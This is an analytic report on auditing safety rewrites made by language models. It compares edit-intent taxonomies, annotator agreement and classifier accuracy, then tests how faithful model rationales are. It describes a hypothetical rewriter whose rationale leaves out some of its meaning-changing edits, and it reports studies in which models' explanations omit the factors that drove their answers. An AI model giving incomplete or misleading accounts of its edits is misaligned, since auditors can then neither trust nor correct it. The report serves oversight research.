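E1 could be a simplification, a fact change or a change of meaning, depending on the taxonomy. "Fact update" doesn't fit the removal of the number, because that label is for changes based on newly available information, and there was none. "Verification" would fit if the model dropped the figure because it had no source, but we can't tell that from the text. "Elaboration" fits the new advice to follow the packet. In IteraTeR, that same advice makes E1 "meaning-changed", because the definition mentions updating and adding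 information but not removing it. If the model had cut the dose without replacing it, the case for "meaning-changed" would be weaker, although the reader would have lost the same information.

The right label for E1 may also depend on how much of the document the labeller sees. Ruan and colleagues give the example of authors who rename their own method. A labeller who sees only one pair of sentences may think the authors have switched methods, and label the edit as a change of meaning. A labeller who sees the whole paper will notice that the name changes everywhere and label the edit "clarity". E1 removes the word "paracetamol", which matters a great deal unless the page's title names the drug.

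The definitions by Ruan and colleagues support two labels for E2, which removes "may". They list modality under "grammar", but their example of a "claim" edit adds an acknowledgement that more research seems necessary. If adding caution changes a claim, removing "may" should change one too, so "claim" is the better label. IteraTeR's guidance is less helpful because it treats the change from "focus" to "exclusively focus" as rephrasing, a shift from a neutral to an emotional tone, although "exclusively" rules out other work. An annotator who followed that example could reasonably label E2 as clarity or style.

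The taxonomies disagree most over E3, which deletes the sentence permitting ibuprofen. Du and colleagues told their annotators to label a deleted sentence "structural flow", their interface's name for coherence, which they group with edits that don't change the meaning. In the papers that Ruan and colleagues studied, added and deleted sentences were always labelled fact/evidence, claim or other, rather than grammar or clarity. An annotator could therefore correctly label E3 an improvement in flow under the first taxonomy and a change of meaning under the second.

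An auditor who reads only the edits labelled "meaning-changed" in a trace that uses IteraTeR's labels will see E1 and E4 but miss E3, and will also miss E2 if it is labelled clarity or style. E1 and E4 are the same two edits that the model's own rationale mentioned. A trace that lists every edit and follows its guidelines correctly could therefore leave this auditor no better informed than the rationale did.

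Part of the remedy is to record the action as well as the intent, as Ruan and colleagues do. "Delete" is a much more reliable label than "coherence" because a program can identify it by aligning the two versions, without guessing at a purpose. An auditor could then read every deletion, whatever its intent label. Ruan and colleagues found that deletions made up only 12% of sentence edits in scientific papers, but safety rewriting may well involve more of them, so the auditor could have a lot to read.

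### Safety edits without a category of their own

The paracetamol text covers only some of what safety rewrites do. The next table lists six typical safety edits and their nearest labels in the taxonomies of Yang, Du and Ruan, in that order.

| Safety edit | Nearest labels | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed | Simplification; coherence or clarity; fact/evidence | Whether the deleted text was dangerous |
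| Warning added | Elaboration; meaning-changed; claim | That the new text is a warning |
| Referral to a professional added | Elaboration; meaning-changed; claim | That the reader must now look elsewhere |
| Claim strengthened or weakened | Copy editing; clarity, style or meaning-changed; claim or grammar | The direction of the change |
| Stance neutralised | Point of view; style; clarity or claim | Whether the stance was harmful |
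| Answer replaced by a refusal | None; meaning-changed; claim or other | That the answer has gone |

Most of these edits get some label, but the labels are too broad. A sound warning, an invented side effect and a paragraph of padding would all be "elaboration". Deleting a bomb recipe, deleting permission to take ibuprofen and trimming an anecdote would all be "simplification".

None of the three taxonomies has a category for changes in the strength of a claim. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Chenhao Tan and Lillian Lee used revisions of academic papers to examine how strongly authors word their statements, but their own 13 intentions don't cover such changes. The statuses that Liao and colleagues gave to claims, such as strengthened, weakened and dropped, would fill this gap better than any intent label from Wikipedia.

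Refusals are the least like anything in the human data. People revising a paper don't replace it with a refusal to write it, and on Wikipedia such an edit would probably be labelled "vandalism". The old macrostructure category comes closest because a refusal changes the gist of the text, but it would also cover a complete rewrite that answers the question well, so it doesn't identify refusals.

"Point of view" is the Wikipedia category closest to a safety label. It applies to text that is objectionable because it is biased, even if it is accurate and well written. It suits some safety rewrites, such as those from Campbell and colleagues' corrector for social bias. For example, it fits an edit in which a model changes a sneering description of an ethnic group into a factual one.

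But neutrality and safety are different goals. Instructions for making a poison can have an encyclopedic tone, and a good warning takes a side. Suppose a model changes "Never take these two drugs together" to "Some doctors advise against taking these two drugs together". The new sentence is more neutral and attributes the opinion, as an encyclopedia might, but it puts the reader in more danger. The "Point of view" category would fit this edit and make it sound like an improvement.

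The label also combines kinds of edit that an auditor would want to separate. A change of tone may leave every claim intact, while removing bias may mean deleting a claim, and applying due weight (how much room an article gives to each view) may mean adding one. Since "copy editing" also covers tone, two careful annotators could label the same softened sentence differently. In IteraTeR, tone comes under "style", which doesn't count as a change of meaning, so a model that neutralised an author's argument could produce a trace full of edits labelled "style".

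### Adding labels for safety

The simplest argument for new labels is that auditors need them to answer their questions. If the trace labels edits as simplification or elaboration, the auditor has to open each one to find out whether, say, it removed a hazard or strengthened a claim.

While building UNIT, Lan and colleagues found that researchers who move to a new kind of text usually invent a taxonomy or adapt an old one. For example, one group that studied news headlines added categories based on its knowledge of journalism. Ruan and colleagues designed their taxonomy so that other fields could add finer labels. Their annotators felt no need for any, but they were labelling scientific papers, where only 2.7% of sentence edits were labelled "other".

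A safety extension might keep the five labels from Ruan and colleagues and add a second, more specific label where one applies. These second labels could include instruction removed, quantity removed, permission removed, warning added, referral added, claim strengthened, claim weakened, stance neutralised and answer refused. E2 would be "claim strengthened", E3 "permission removed" and E4 "referral added". E1 would get "quantity removed" and also "referral added", because it sends the reader to the packet. No known study has tried labels like these on safety rewrites, so it's unclear whether people could apply them consistently.

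"Hazard removed" is not on that list because it includes a judgment. Applying it to E1 assumes that the 4 g limit was a hazard, which is debatable. An auditor who trusted the label would have no reason to check the edit, and if the rewriting model had applied the label, it would in effect have approved its own edit. "Quantity removed" describes the same change and leaves the judgment to the auditor. There is a precedent for such plain names in a 2022 taxonomy by Dheeraj Rajagopal and colleagues, one of those merged into UNIT, which renamed the Wikipedia list's "simplification" category "remove existing information".

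More labels may mean more overlap. "Speak to a pharmacist if you are unsure" is a referral, but it also works as a mild warning. Lan and colleagues dealt with similar cases in UNIT by nesting narrow categories under the broad category they matched. Two people who can't agree whether E4 is a warning or a referral can then still agree that it adds content. A longer list isn't necessarily harder to use. On revisions from IteraTeR's own collection, three annotators agreed slightly more often with UNIT than with IteraTeR's six labels. However, Lan and colleagues found that some categories belonged under two parents, and they picked one while admitting that not everybody would agree.

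Rare categories are a harder problem because annotators get little practice with them and classifiers have few examples to learn from. In the random sample of nearly 5,000 revisions that Yang and colleagues started with, "point of view" applied to only 0.3%, or about 15. Some researchers have merged rare categories into broader ones. For example, UNIT's history of the field includes a taxonomy of student essays that did this with "rebuttal" because rebuttals hardly ever occurred. Yang and colleagues instead found more examples by searching editors' comments for words such as "neutral". They added 200 revisions for each of 11 intentions and acknowledged that this distorted the overall mix.

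A developer could probably find examples more easily among the many rewrites made for Constitutional AI. These were all meant to remove harmful content, so deleted instructions should be common. Strengthened claims may be rare even there, but merging them into a common category such as "clarity" would make classification easier at the expense of a less useful trace.

Some edits have several purposes. IteraTeR assumes one intention per edit, although its annotators could tick a box for additional ones. One label may be too few for E1, a single replacement that removes a quantity and the drug's name and adds a referral. An auditor could split E1 into smaller edits, but the trace might then no longer show that the advice about the packet replaced the dose. Allowing several labels avoids this problem, but if most edits carry three or four, filtering by label no longer saves much reading. A sensible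 rule might be to show an edit whenever any of its labels is on the auditor's list, and to accept some false alarms.

A short description could also accompany each label. The 2026 survey by Lan and colleagues describes writing assistants that combine a coarse intention with a free-text description of the edit, and reports that this improves the revisions they generate. In an audit trace, "claim: possibility changed to certainty" would cover E2 without a new category. The description could still be wrong, but every edit would need one, so the model couldn't leave out E2 and E3 as it did in its rationale.

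The survey supports the general shape of such a scheme. It proposes a shared core of intentions with extensions for each field, so that results stay comparable, and calls for models that can assign several intentions to one edit. It also suggests that edit intentions may help to make revisions auditable, and to justify and explain them, in legal, medical and policy drafting. It lists evaluating revisions made by models as another promising use. However, it mentions auditing in only one sentence, in a list of future applications, many of which it describes as exploratory, and it cites no study that used intent labels for an audit.

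## How reliably people and classifiers assign intent labels

The third premise in the argument for labelled traces is that people and classifiers can label intent reliably. People can do so fairly well after enough training. Early classifiers made many mistakes, especially when a small rewording changed the meaning of a sentence. Newer models do better, but researchers have tested them on human edits, not on safety rewrites.

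### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators can agree often even if they are guessing. Suppose each of them marks 90 out of 100 edits as harmless and 10 as changes of meaning. If both chose at random, they would still agree on about 82 edits, simply because most edits get the common label. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. The usual measure is kappa:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

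where *A* is the share of edits on which the annotators agreed and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the two annotators agreed on 91 edits, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

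### How well people agree

These are the main agreement figures for the taxonomies that an auditor might borrow:

| Study | Annotators | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Four students, three hours of training | Cronbach's alpha | 0.782 |
| Du and colleagues | Crowd workers who passed a test, plus linguists | Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Six master's students, 15 hours of training | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.78 |
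| Lan and colleagues, using Du's labels | Three new annotators, two practice rounds | Fleiss' kappa | 0.37 |
| Lan and colleagues, using Ruan's labels | The same three annotators | Fleiss' kappa | 0.29 |

Training annotators seems to improve their agreement a lot. Ruan and colleagues first measured agreement of 0.40 on a practice set of five papers. They then discussed the disagreements and common mistakes with the annotators, had them label the set again, and held further meetings between batches of the main labelling task. Agreement was 0.75 after the first batch and 0.78 by the end.

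The last two rows come from the tests of UNIT, the taxonomy that merged 24 older ones. Lan and colleagues trained three new annotators on each taxonomy with guidelines, demonstrations and two rounds of practice. With Ruan's labels, annotators scored 0.51 in the second practice round but 0.29 in the main test. With UNIT's labels, annotators scored 0.40 and 0.41 on the two collections of edits in the test.

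The drop from 0.78 to 0.29 suggests that the higher score depended heavily on training and supervision, so an auditor who simply hands Ruan's definitions to a few colleagues probably won't match it. The drop doesn't prove that the definitions are poor, because the new annotators worked on different papers, saw pairs of passages instead of whole documents, and had less training. The people who built the competing taxonomy also ran the test.

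Agreement also varies by label. In Yang and colleagues' data, it was 0.894 for vandalism and 0.800 for copy editing, but 0.629 for "point of view", the Wikipedia category closest to a safety label. It was 0.528 for simplification, the label that best fits the deleted ibuprofen sentence (E3) in the paracetamol example.

Some disagreements between annotators would matter little to an auditor. In Du and colleagues' collection, IteraTeR, at least one of the three annotators dissented on 312 of the 393 edits labelled "coherence". In 69% of those disagreements, the alternative was "clarity". Both labels are for edits that preserve meaning, so an auditor looking for changes of meaning would skip the edit either way. A disagreement between "clarity" and "meaning-changed" is much more serious, but kappa counts both equally.

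### Why the figures are hard to compare

It would be a mistake to conclude from the table that Wikipedia labels are as reliable as Ruan's because both scored 0.78. Cronbach's alpha, which Yang and colleagues used, measures how consistent a group's combined ratings are, and it rises as the group gets larger. If *k* annotators all agree with one another about equally well, with an average correlation of *r* between any two, then

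α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With four annotators, an alpha of 0.782 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.47 between two annotators. For "point of view", the correlation is about 0.30. Correlation and kappa are similar when annotators use a label equally often, so the Wikipedia result is probably closer to IteraTeR's 0.50 than to Ruan's 0.78.

The annotators' tasks also differed. Yang and colleagues asked for one or more labels for a whole saved revision, while the others asked for a single intent per edit. Ruan and colleagues' annotators also chose an action, such as "add" or "delete". Actions are easier to identify than intents, which may have raised the score.

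IteraTeR's 0.50 should be read with similar caution. Agreement among the crowd workers alone was 0.36, and it rose because the linguists then relabelled the edits on which no label had a majority.

The mix of edits affects kappa because it changes how much agreement is expected by chance. Lan and colleagues sampled edits by category, so rare labels came up more often than they would in ordinary revisions. The same annotators, working just as carefully, could get a different kappa on a more typical sample.

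### Measuring a classifier

Researchers usually score a classifier against the label that most annotators chose. For a label such as "meaning-changed", precision is the share of edits the classifier gave that label where most annotators agreed, and recall is the share of edits most annotators gave that label that the classifier also found. When precision is low, the auditor wastes time checking wrongly labelled edits, and when recall is low, the auditor doesn't see some of the changes they were looking for.

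F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, while micro-F1 pools all labelling decisions before computing the score, so common labels affect it most. For an audit, recall on meaning changes is more informative than either average.

### Three early classifiers

Yang and colleagues' best classifier uses a separate decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to predict whether each intention applies to a revision. The trees use 218 features of the revision. Most describe the difference between the two versions, such as how many numbers or links changed. Others come from the editor's comment, the editor's account, and tools that detect vandalism and reverted edits. The classifier's micro-F1 was 0.621, and it predicted the full set of labels correctly for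 43% of revisions.

Editors' comments helped the classifier, particularly with rare labels. Removing them lowered micro-F1 from 0.621 to 0.583 and macro-F1 more sharply, from 0.597 to 0.487. A classifier that used only comments had a micro-F1 of 0.528. The benefit for rare labels may be exaggerated, because Yang and colleagues had found many of their rare examples by searching comments for keywords, and the classifier's comment features also detected keywords. A safety rewrite has no editor's comment, and if the model's rationale were used instead, the label would depend partly on the account that the auditor wants to check.

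Du and colleagues used RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that they trained to read the old and new text and choose one label. They trained it on 3,254 edits and tested it on 364:

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Meaning-changed | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Style | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

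The model identified grammar corrections well, but these are the least useful edits for an auditor to detect. When it labelled an edit "meaning-changed", it was wrong more often than right. Its perfect precision for "style" is misleading because it found only about one in fourteen style edits.

Ruan and colleagues prompted Llama2-70B without training it further. Each prompt included a few fixed examples with a label and a reason, plus three examples chosen to resemble the edit being labelled. To choose these three, a program represented each sentence as a list of numbers, subtracted the old sentence's list from the new one's, and looked for training edits with a similar difference. In preliminary tests, the model was more accurate when the examples gave the label before the reason (0.62) than after it (0.53).

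On the full test of 8,937 edits, accuracy was 0.70 and macro-F1 was 0.69. Always answering "fact/evidence" would have given an accuracy of 0.46. The model overused the "clarity" label, applying it wrongly to about 700 fact changes, which is 7.84% of all test edits and about one in six of the fact changes.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of edit. For added and deleted sentences, the model found 80% of the fact changes and 73% of the claim changes. For reworded sentences, it found 48% of the fact changes and only 1% of the claim changes. The published error rates imply that it labelled about nine in ten of those claim changes "clarity".

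In the paracetamol example, the edit from "may lower" to "lowers" (E2) is this kind of change. This classifier would almost certainly have labelled it "clarity", although its overall accuracy seems fairly good.

### Newer models

Those classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have more recently tried training larger models on labelled edits and writing better prompts for models without that training.

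Liu and Litman (2025), in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on IteraTeR. To save memory, they updated only the layers that were learning most at each step, and they compared this with updating every layer. Updating every layer gave macro-F1 scores of about 52 out of 100, compared with 46 for a retrained RoBERTa. For "meaning-changed", the best F1 score with their selective method was 63, from a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. RoBERTa scored 54, and most of the other results for that label were between 55 and 57.

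That is a modest gain for models many times larger than RoBERTa. One reason may be the small amount of training data, which includes very few examples of some labels. Another may be the labels themselves, since even an excellent model can't predict the majority choice every time if three annotators often disagree. Liu and Litman say they lacked the computing power to test larger models, such as those with 70 billion parameters.

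They report a much higher score for a simpler task. To prepare a collection of school essays, they used a small classifier that only separates surface edits from content edits. Its F1 score was 0.96 on the college writing used to develop it. An auditor could start with this two-way choice and add finer labels later. However, the score combines all edits, so the classifier could share the weakness of Ruan's without the score showing it. A deleted sentence is much easier to recognise as a content change than a deleted "may".

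*WikiSTAR* (2026) uses more capable models to classify edits to scientific Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a macro-F1 of 0.69 when the prompt included a one-sentence definition of each label. This rose to 0.82 when the prompt also required the model to decide first whether an edit was scientific, and added warnings about common mistakes to the definitions.

Across three domains, GPT-5.4 found between 88% and 98% of the edits that removed scientific information, with a precision of 0.79 to 0.89, which is particularly encouraging for an auditor. It did worse on edits that added a clarification, where F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. This fits the idea that labels for visible changes, such as "information removed", are easier to apply than labels that require a judgment about purpose. The articles, labels and models all differ from those in the earlier studies, so the rise from about 0.5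 to 0.82 does not measure progress on one task.

### What the error rates mean for an auditor

Suppose an auditor runs IteraTeR's original RoBERTa classifier on 448 edits, of which 100 change the meaning, the same share as in IteraTeR (22.3%). With a recall of 0.69, the classifier catches 69 of the 100 meaning changes and misses 31. Its precision is 0.44, so it flags about 157 edits in total, and about 88 of those are false alarms.

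The auditor reads 157 edits instead of 448, but about one in nine of the unread edits changes the meaning.

Safety rewrites may contain more meaning changes than ordinary revisions, since their purpose is to change what a text tells the reader. The second column below assumes that half the edits change the meaning, and that the classifier still catches 69% of those and wrongly flags about 25% of the rest.

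| | 22% change the meaning | 50% change the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning changes among 448 edits | 100 | 224 |
| Edits flagged | 157 | 211 |
| Meaning changes caught | 69 | 155 |
| Meaning changes missed | 31 | 69 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Meaning changes among unflagged edits | 11% | 29% |

Precision rises to 0.73 because there are more real changes to find and fewer harmless edits to flag by mistake, though the classifier is no better than before. A developer who reported only precision could give the impression that the audit had improved, even though the auditor would miss more than twice as many changes.

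The calculation is also rough because the test set had only 364 edits, of which probably about 80 were changes of meaning. With so few, the true recall could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower than 0.69.

An auditor who has to approve or reject a single rewrite may care more about the chance of catching every change than about average recall. The paracetamol rewrite contains four meaning changes. If the classifier's errors are independent, a recall of 0.69 gives it about a 23% chance (0.69⁴) of catching all four. At a recall of 0.88, the lowest that *WikiSTAR* reports for removed information, the chance is 60%. A classifier would need a recall of nearly 0.99 to catch all four 95% of the time.

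The errors may well not be independent. A classifier might handle one topic or style of writing well and another badly, so its misses would cluster in certain rewrites. It would then catch all four changes more than 23% of the time, up to a maximum of 69%, but it would also miss several changes in the same rewrite more often.

Even with these figures, a classifier could be useful for ordering the edits an auditor reads, as long as it isn't used to choose which ones to skip. A developer could also lower the threshold for flagging an edit, which raises recall but causes more false alarms. How much this helps depends on how many false alarms the auditor can tolerate.

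### Will the scores hold for safety rewrites?

A search of the preprint server arXiv for intent classifiers tested on text revised by models found no direct test on safety rewrites. The published tests still rely heavily on human revisions. For example, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (November 2026) compares newer models with older, specially trained ones, and its tasks include 2,312 edits from Ruan's dataset, all made by researchers revising their scientific papers.

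There are good reasons to expect different results on safety rewrites, and the clearest concerns deletions. Liu and Litman (2026), in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation*, break down IteraTeR's labels by action:

| Action | Edits | Labelled "meaning-changed" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 689 | 342 | 50% |
| Delete | 615 | 11 | 2% |
| Modify | 2,714 | 543 | 20% |

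A model trained on these labels will learn that deletions almost never change the meaning. That assumption would be seriously wrong for safety rewrites, which often work by deleting things. An auditor can also learn almost nothing about deletions from the recall of 0.69, because only 11 of the 896 meaning changes in the collection are deletions.

More training on the same data wouldn't solve this problem, because a classifier that reproduced IteraTeR's labels perfectly would still label most deletions harmless. Ruan's labels have the opposite tendency, so a classifier trained on them should flag the deleted permission to take ibuprofen, but also every trimmed anecdote.

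The type of text could also matter. IteraTeR covers only formal writing, and Ruan's collection contains only scientific papers in English. A safety rewrite may instead revise a chatbot's advice to someone who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. Lan and colleagues warn in their survey that automatic labelling is sensitive to a change of field and to the annotation guidelines.

Models probably also make a different mix of edits. Human drafts contain typing errors and clumsy grammar, and classifiers label corrections to these most accurately. A model's draft has few such errors. With fewer of these easy edits, overall accuracy could fall even if the classifier labels every other kind of edit just as well.

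Tian and colleagues point out that earlier work on classifying intentions assumes that someone has already marked where each revision begins and ends. A trace of a safety rewrite would have to rely on a program for this, and if the program wrongly merges two edits, no single label will describe both. The published scores do not include such errors.

A current model doesn't need thousands of labelled examples, which is the strongest reason for optimism. A developer could give it definitions written for safety edits, such as "permission removed" or "claim strengthened", and warn it about likely confusions, as in *WikiSTAR*. This would avoid IteraTeR's convention about deletions. Some safety edits may also be easy to recognise. For example, there is little doubt about the purpose of a new sentence telling the reader to see a doctor. It is harder to predict whether the model would notice that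 "may" had been removed.

A developer could test with fairly little effort how reliably people and classifiers assign the new labels. Several people would first label the same sample of edits from real safety rewrites, to check whether they agree. If they do, their majority labels could be used to score a classifier. The sample would need roughly 140 meaning-changing edits to estimate a recall of around 0.9 to within five percentage points. It should include plenty of reworded sentences as well as deletions, with a separate score for each, because a classifier could have a good average and still miss almost every strengthened claim.

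## Whether labels and rationales are faithful to the change and its cause

Annotators can agree on a label and all be wrong. If every annotator and classifier called the change from "may lower" to "lowers" (E2) a clarity edit, they would agree perfectly, but an auditor who trusted them would miss that the claim had been strengthened. The fourth premise in the argument for labelled traces is therefore that labels must accurately describe the change in the text and, for some purposes, its cause.

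Anyone can check whether a label describes an edit accurately by comparing the text before and after. Finding the edit's cause is harder, because the two versions can't establish it and the model's own explanation is weak evidence. An auditor who needs the cause will usually learn more by rerunning the rewriter without the rule that supposedly produced the edit.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

Much of the research on explanations uses a distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful, because the judge may then rely on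 reasoning the model never used.

Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" to mean process faithfulness, or whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning. They argue that people can't judge this, since anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against scoring explanations with human-supplied labels, because such labels reflect what people think the model should do. Text faithfulness concerns only the two versions of the text, so people can judge it by reading both. A classifier's score against annotators' majority labels is therefore evidence of text faithfulness at best, and a classifier with a perfect score could still be wrong about every cause.

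One way to check whether an edit preserved the meaning is to look for a case where one version would be true and the other false. Suppose that regular heavy drinking lowers the safe dose of paracetamol for some people but not for others. "May lower" would still be accurate, but "lowers" would be misleading at best. IteraTeR groups "clarity" with the edits that preserve meaning, so that label is false for E2. Ruan and colleagues define clarity more loosely, to include edits that amplify the meaning, but "lowers" seems to do more than amplify "may lower", because it rules out something that the old sentence allowed.

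The label "clarity" could still be right about the cause of E2, since the model may have dropped "may" because its training favoured short, direct sentences. The rationale "I tightened the wording" would then describe the process accurately but mislead an auditor about the change to the text. For E1, which removes the dose, the label "quantity removed" describes the change accurately but doesn't give its cause.

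| Description | True of the text? | True of the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| E2: "clarity" | No | Possibly |
| E1: "quantity removed" | Yes | Gives no cause |
| E1: "I removed the dose because a safety rule forbids doses" | Yes | Unknown without more evidence |

### Why two versions can't establish a cause

The argument has four premises:

1. The classifier sees only the original and the rewrite.
2. The same original and rewrite can result from different causes.
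3. Given the same two texts, the classifier assigns the same label, whatever the cause was.
4. A label can establish a cause only if a different cause would have led to a different label.

If all four are true, the classifier's label can't establish the cause of an edit.

The first premise is true of most classifiers in this field, though Yang and colleagues' Wikipedia classifier also used editors' comments and account details. The third is true of any classifier that doesn't answer at random, and answering at random wouldn't help.

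The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A rewriter with a written rule against stating doses could produce exactly the same paracetamol rewrite as one that had only learned to avoid numbers.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created pairs of models that should give the same answer for different reasons. They altered one model's knowledge so that Berlin was the capital of France, and another's so that London was. Both models should answer no to "Is Paris the capital of France?", and someone who saw only the question and the answer couldn't tell which model had produced it.

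Some tests of explanations assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This seems to contradict the second premise. But even if the assumption held for models that agree on every possible input, it wouldn't hold for models that agree on only one. The two altered models would give different answers to "Is London the capital of France?", but an auditor with a single rewrite has no second question on which to compare them.

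The fourth premise allows evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose a developer found by experiment that a rule against doses caused 90% of the dose removals in its system. A classifier that recognised a dose removal could then reasonably label the rule as the likely cause. But the 90% would come from the experiment, which the developer would have to repeat after any substantial change to the rules or the model.

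### When an auditor needs the cause

A defender of labelled traces can reply that most audits don't need to establish why the model made an edit. Readers who aren't told that paracetamol and ibuprofen can be taken together lose the same information whether the model deleted that sentence (E3) as a precaution or to save space. An auditor can reject the rewrite for that loss alone.

This reply is convincing for a decision about one rewrite, but weaker when the decision affects other texts. A developer who wants to restore doses to the rewrites needs to know whether to change a written rule or retrain the model. An auditor who approves a rewriter for a million web pages needs some idea of what it will do to pages that nobody has read. If the model deleted the ibuprofen sentence because of a safety rule, it may delete similar permissions everywhere. If it was only shortening the text, it may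 keep them on short pages and delete warnings on long ones.

### What critiques reveal about revisions

A rationale might provide information that a classifier can't, because the model that writes it also made the edits. In Constitutional AI, the model writes a critique before it revises, so the critique can influence the revision, whereas a rationale written after the rewrite cannot.

In samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Revisions that followed a critique scored higher for harmlessness in small models, but only slightly higher in large ones.

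The large models therefore didn't need a critique to remove most of the harm. Their critiques may still have had an effect, because Bai and colleagues compared overall scores, and two sets of revisions can have the same average score but contain different edits. For example, a model might delete a dose after a critique, but keep the dose and add a warning without one. But when a sound revision follows an inaccurate critique, the critique is unlikely to be the whole reason for the revision. An auditor shouldn't assume that a criticism caused an edit just because it came first.

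Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer could use that text as a rationale. However, the text is becoming less complete because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

A post-hoc rationale can also sound right for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes models' convincing explanations partly to training on a huge range of human writing and partly to human feedback. Neither kind of training gives a model much practice in describing its own workings. A model that writes "I removed a specific dose" could have learned to do so from careful human editors.

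### Changing the input to test the explanation

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer without knowing how the model works inside. They change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the explanation.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else. If gender had played no part, the model should still have preferred the 26-year-old, but it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations still didn't mention gender.

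Their full method applies this idea to every concept in a question:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, such as the applicants' ages.
2. The helper writes new versions of the question, each with one concept removed or replaced.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times, with explanations.
4. The researchers calculate how much each concept affects the answers.
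5. They calculate how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.
6. They measure how well the two sets of results match.

For step 4, let *P* be the model's probabilities for each answer to the original question, and *P*′ its probabilities after one change to a concept. The concept's causal effect is the average, over all the changes tried, of

*D*(*P*′ ‖ *P*) = Σ *P*′(*y*) log [*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)],

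where the sum covers every possible answer *y*. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the change makes no difference and grows as the answers shift. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the causal effects and the rates at which the explanations mention each concept. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the explanations reveal little about which concepts mattered.

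Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The bracketed ranges are 90% credible intervals, each with a 90% probability of containing the true score under the researchers' statistical model.

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
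| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but they suggest that the explanations gave some information about what influenced the answers and left out a good deal. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it. Claude almost always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had a much smaller effect.

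Matton and colleagues told three models about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, one of whom had asked for help with measurements, and asked which man was generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous as before. The mention of wealth had apparently made the models more cautious, but their explanations left it out. The researchers think safety training is the likely reason.

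A safety rewriter might similarly delete a sentence because of its safety training but say the reason was that the sentence was unclear. This extrapolates from multiple-choice answers by models that are now old. The helper model also made some mistakes, and the method has trouble with concepts that tend to change together.

### Whether the tests themselves work

As *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out, all these tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they measure consistency rather than faithfulness. A model with faithful explanations should pass them, but a model might also pass if it produces its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree.

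Zaman and Srivastava used their altered models to check whether such tests can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. For the model altered to treat Berlin as the capital of France, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful and the same sentence with "London" in place of "Berlin" is not, so a good metric should score the Berlin explanation higher. They counted how often seven metrics did this on four tasks (checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions), using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The baseline for guessing was 0.50.

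No metric was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. The most reliable one rewords the beginning of the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. Its eight scores ranged from 0.509 to 0.609, and only five were significantly above 0.50. Another metric, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.824 for Qwen and 0.280 for Gemma on fact-checking, so a developer who had tried it only on Qwen would have been badly misled about its reliability. On the multi-step questions, no metric was significantly better than guessing.

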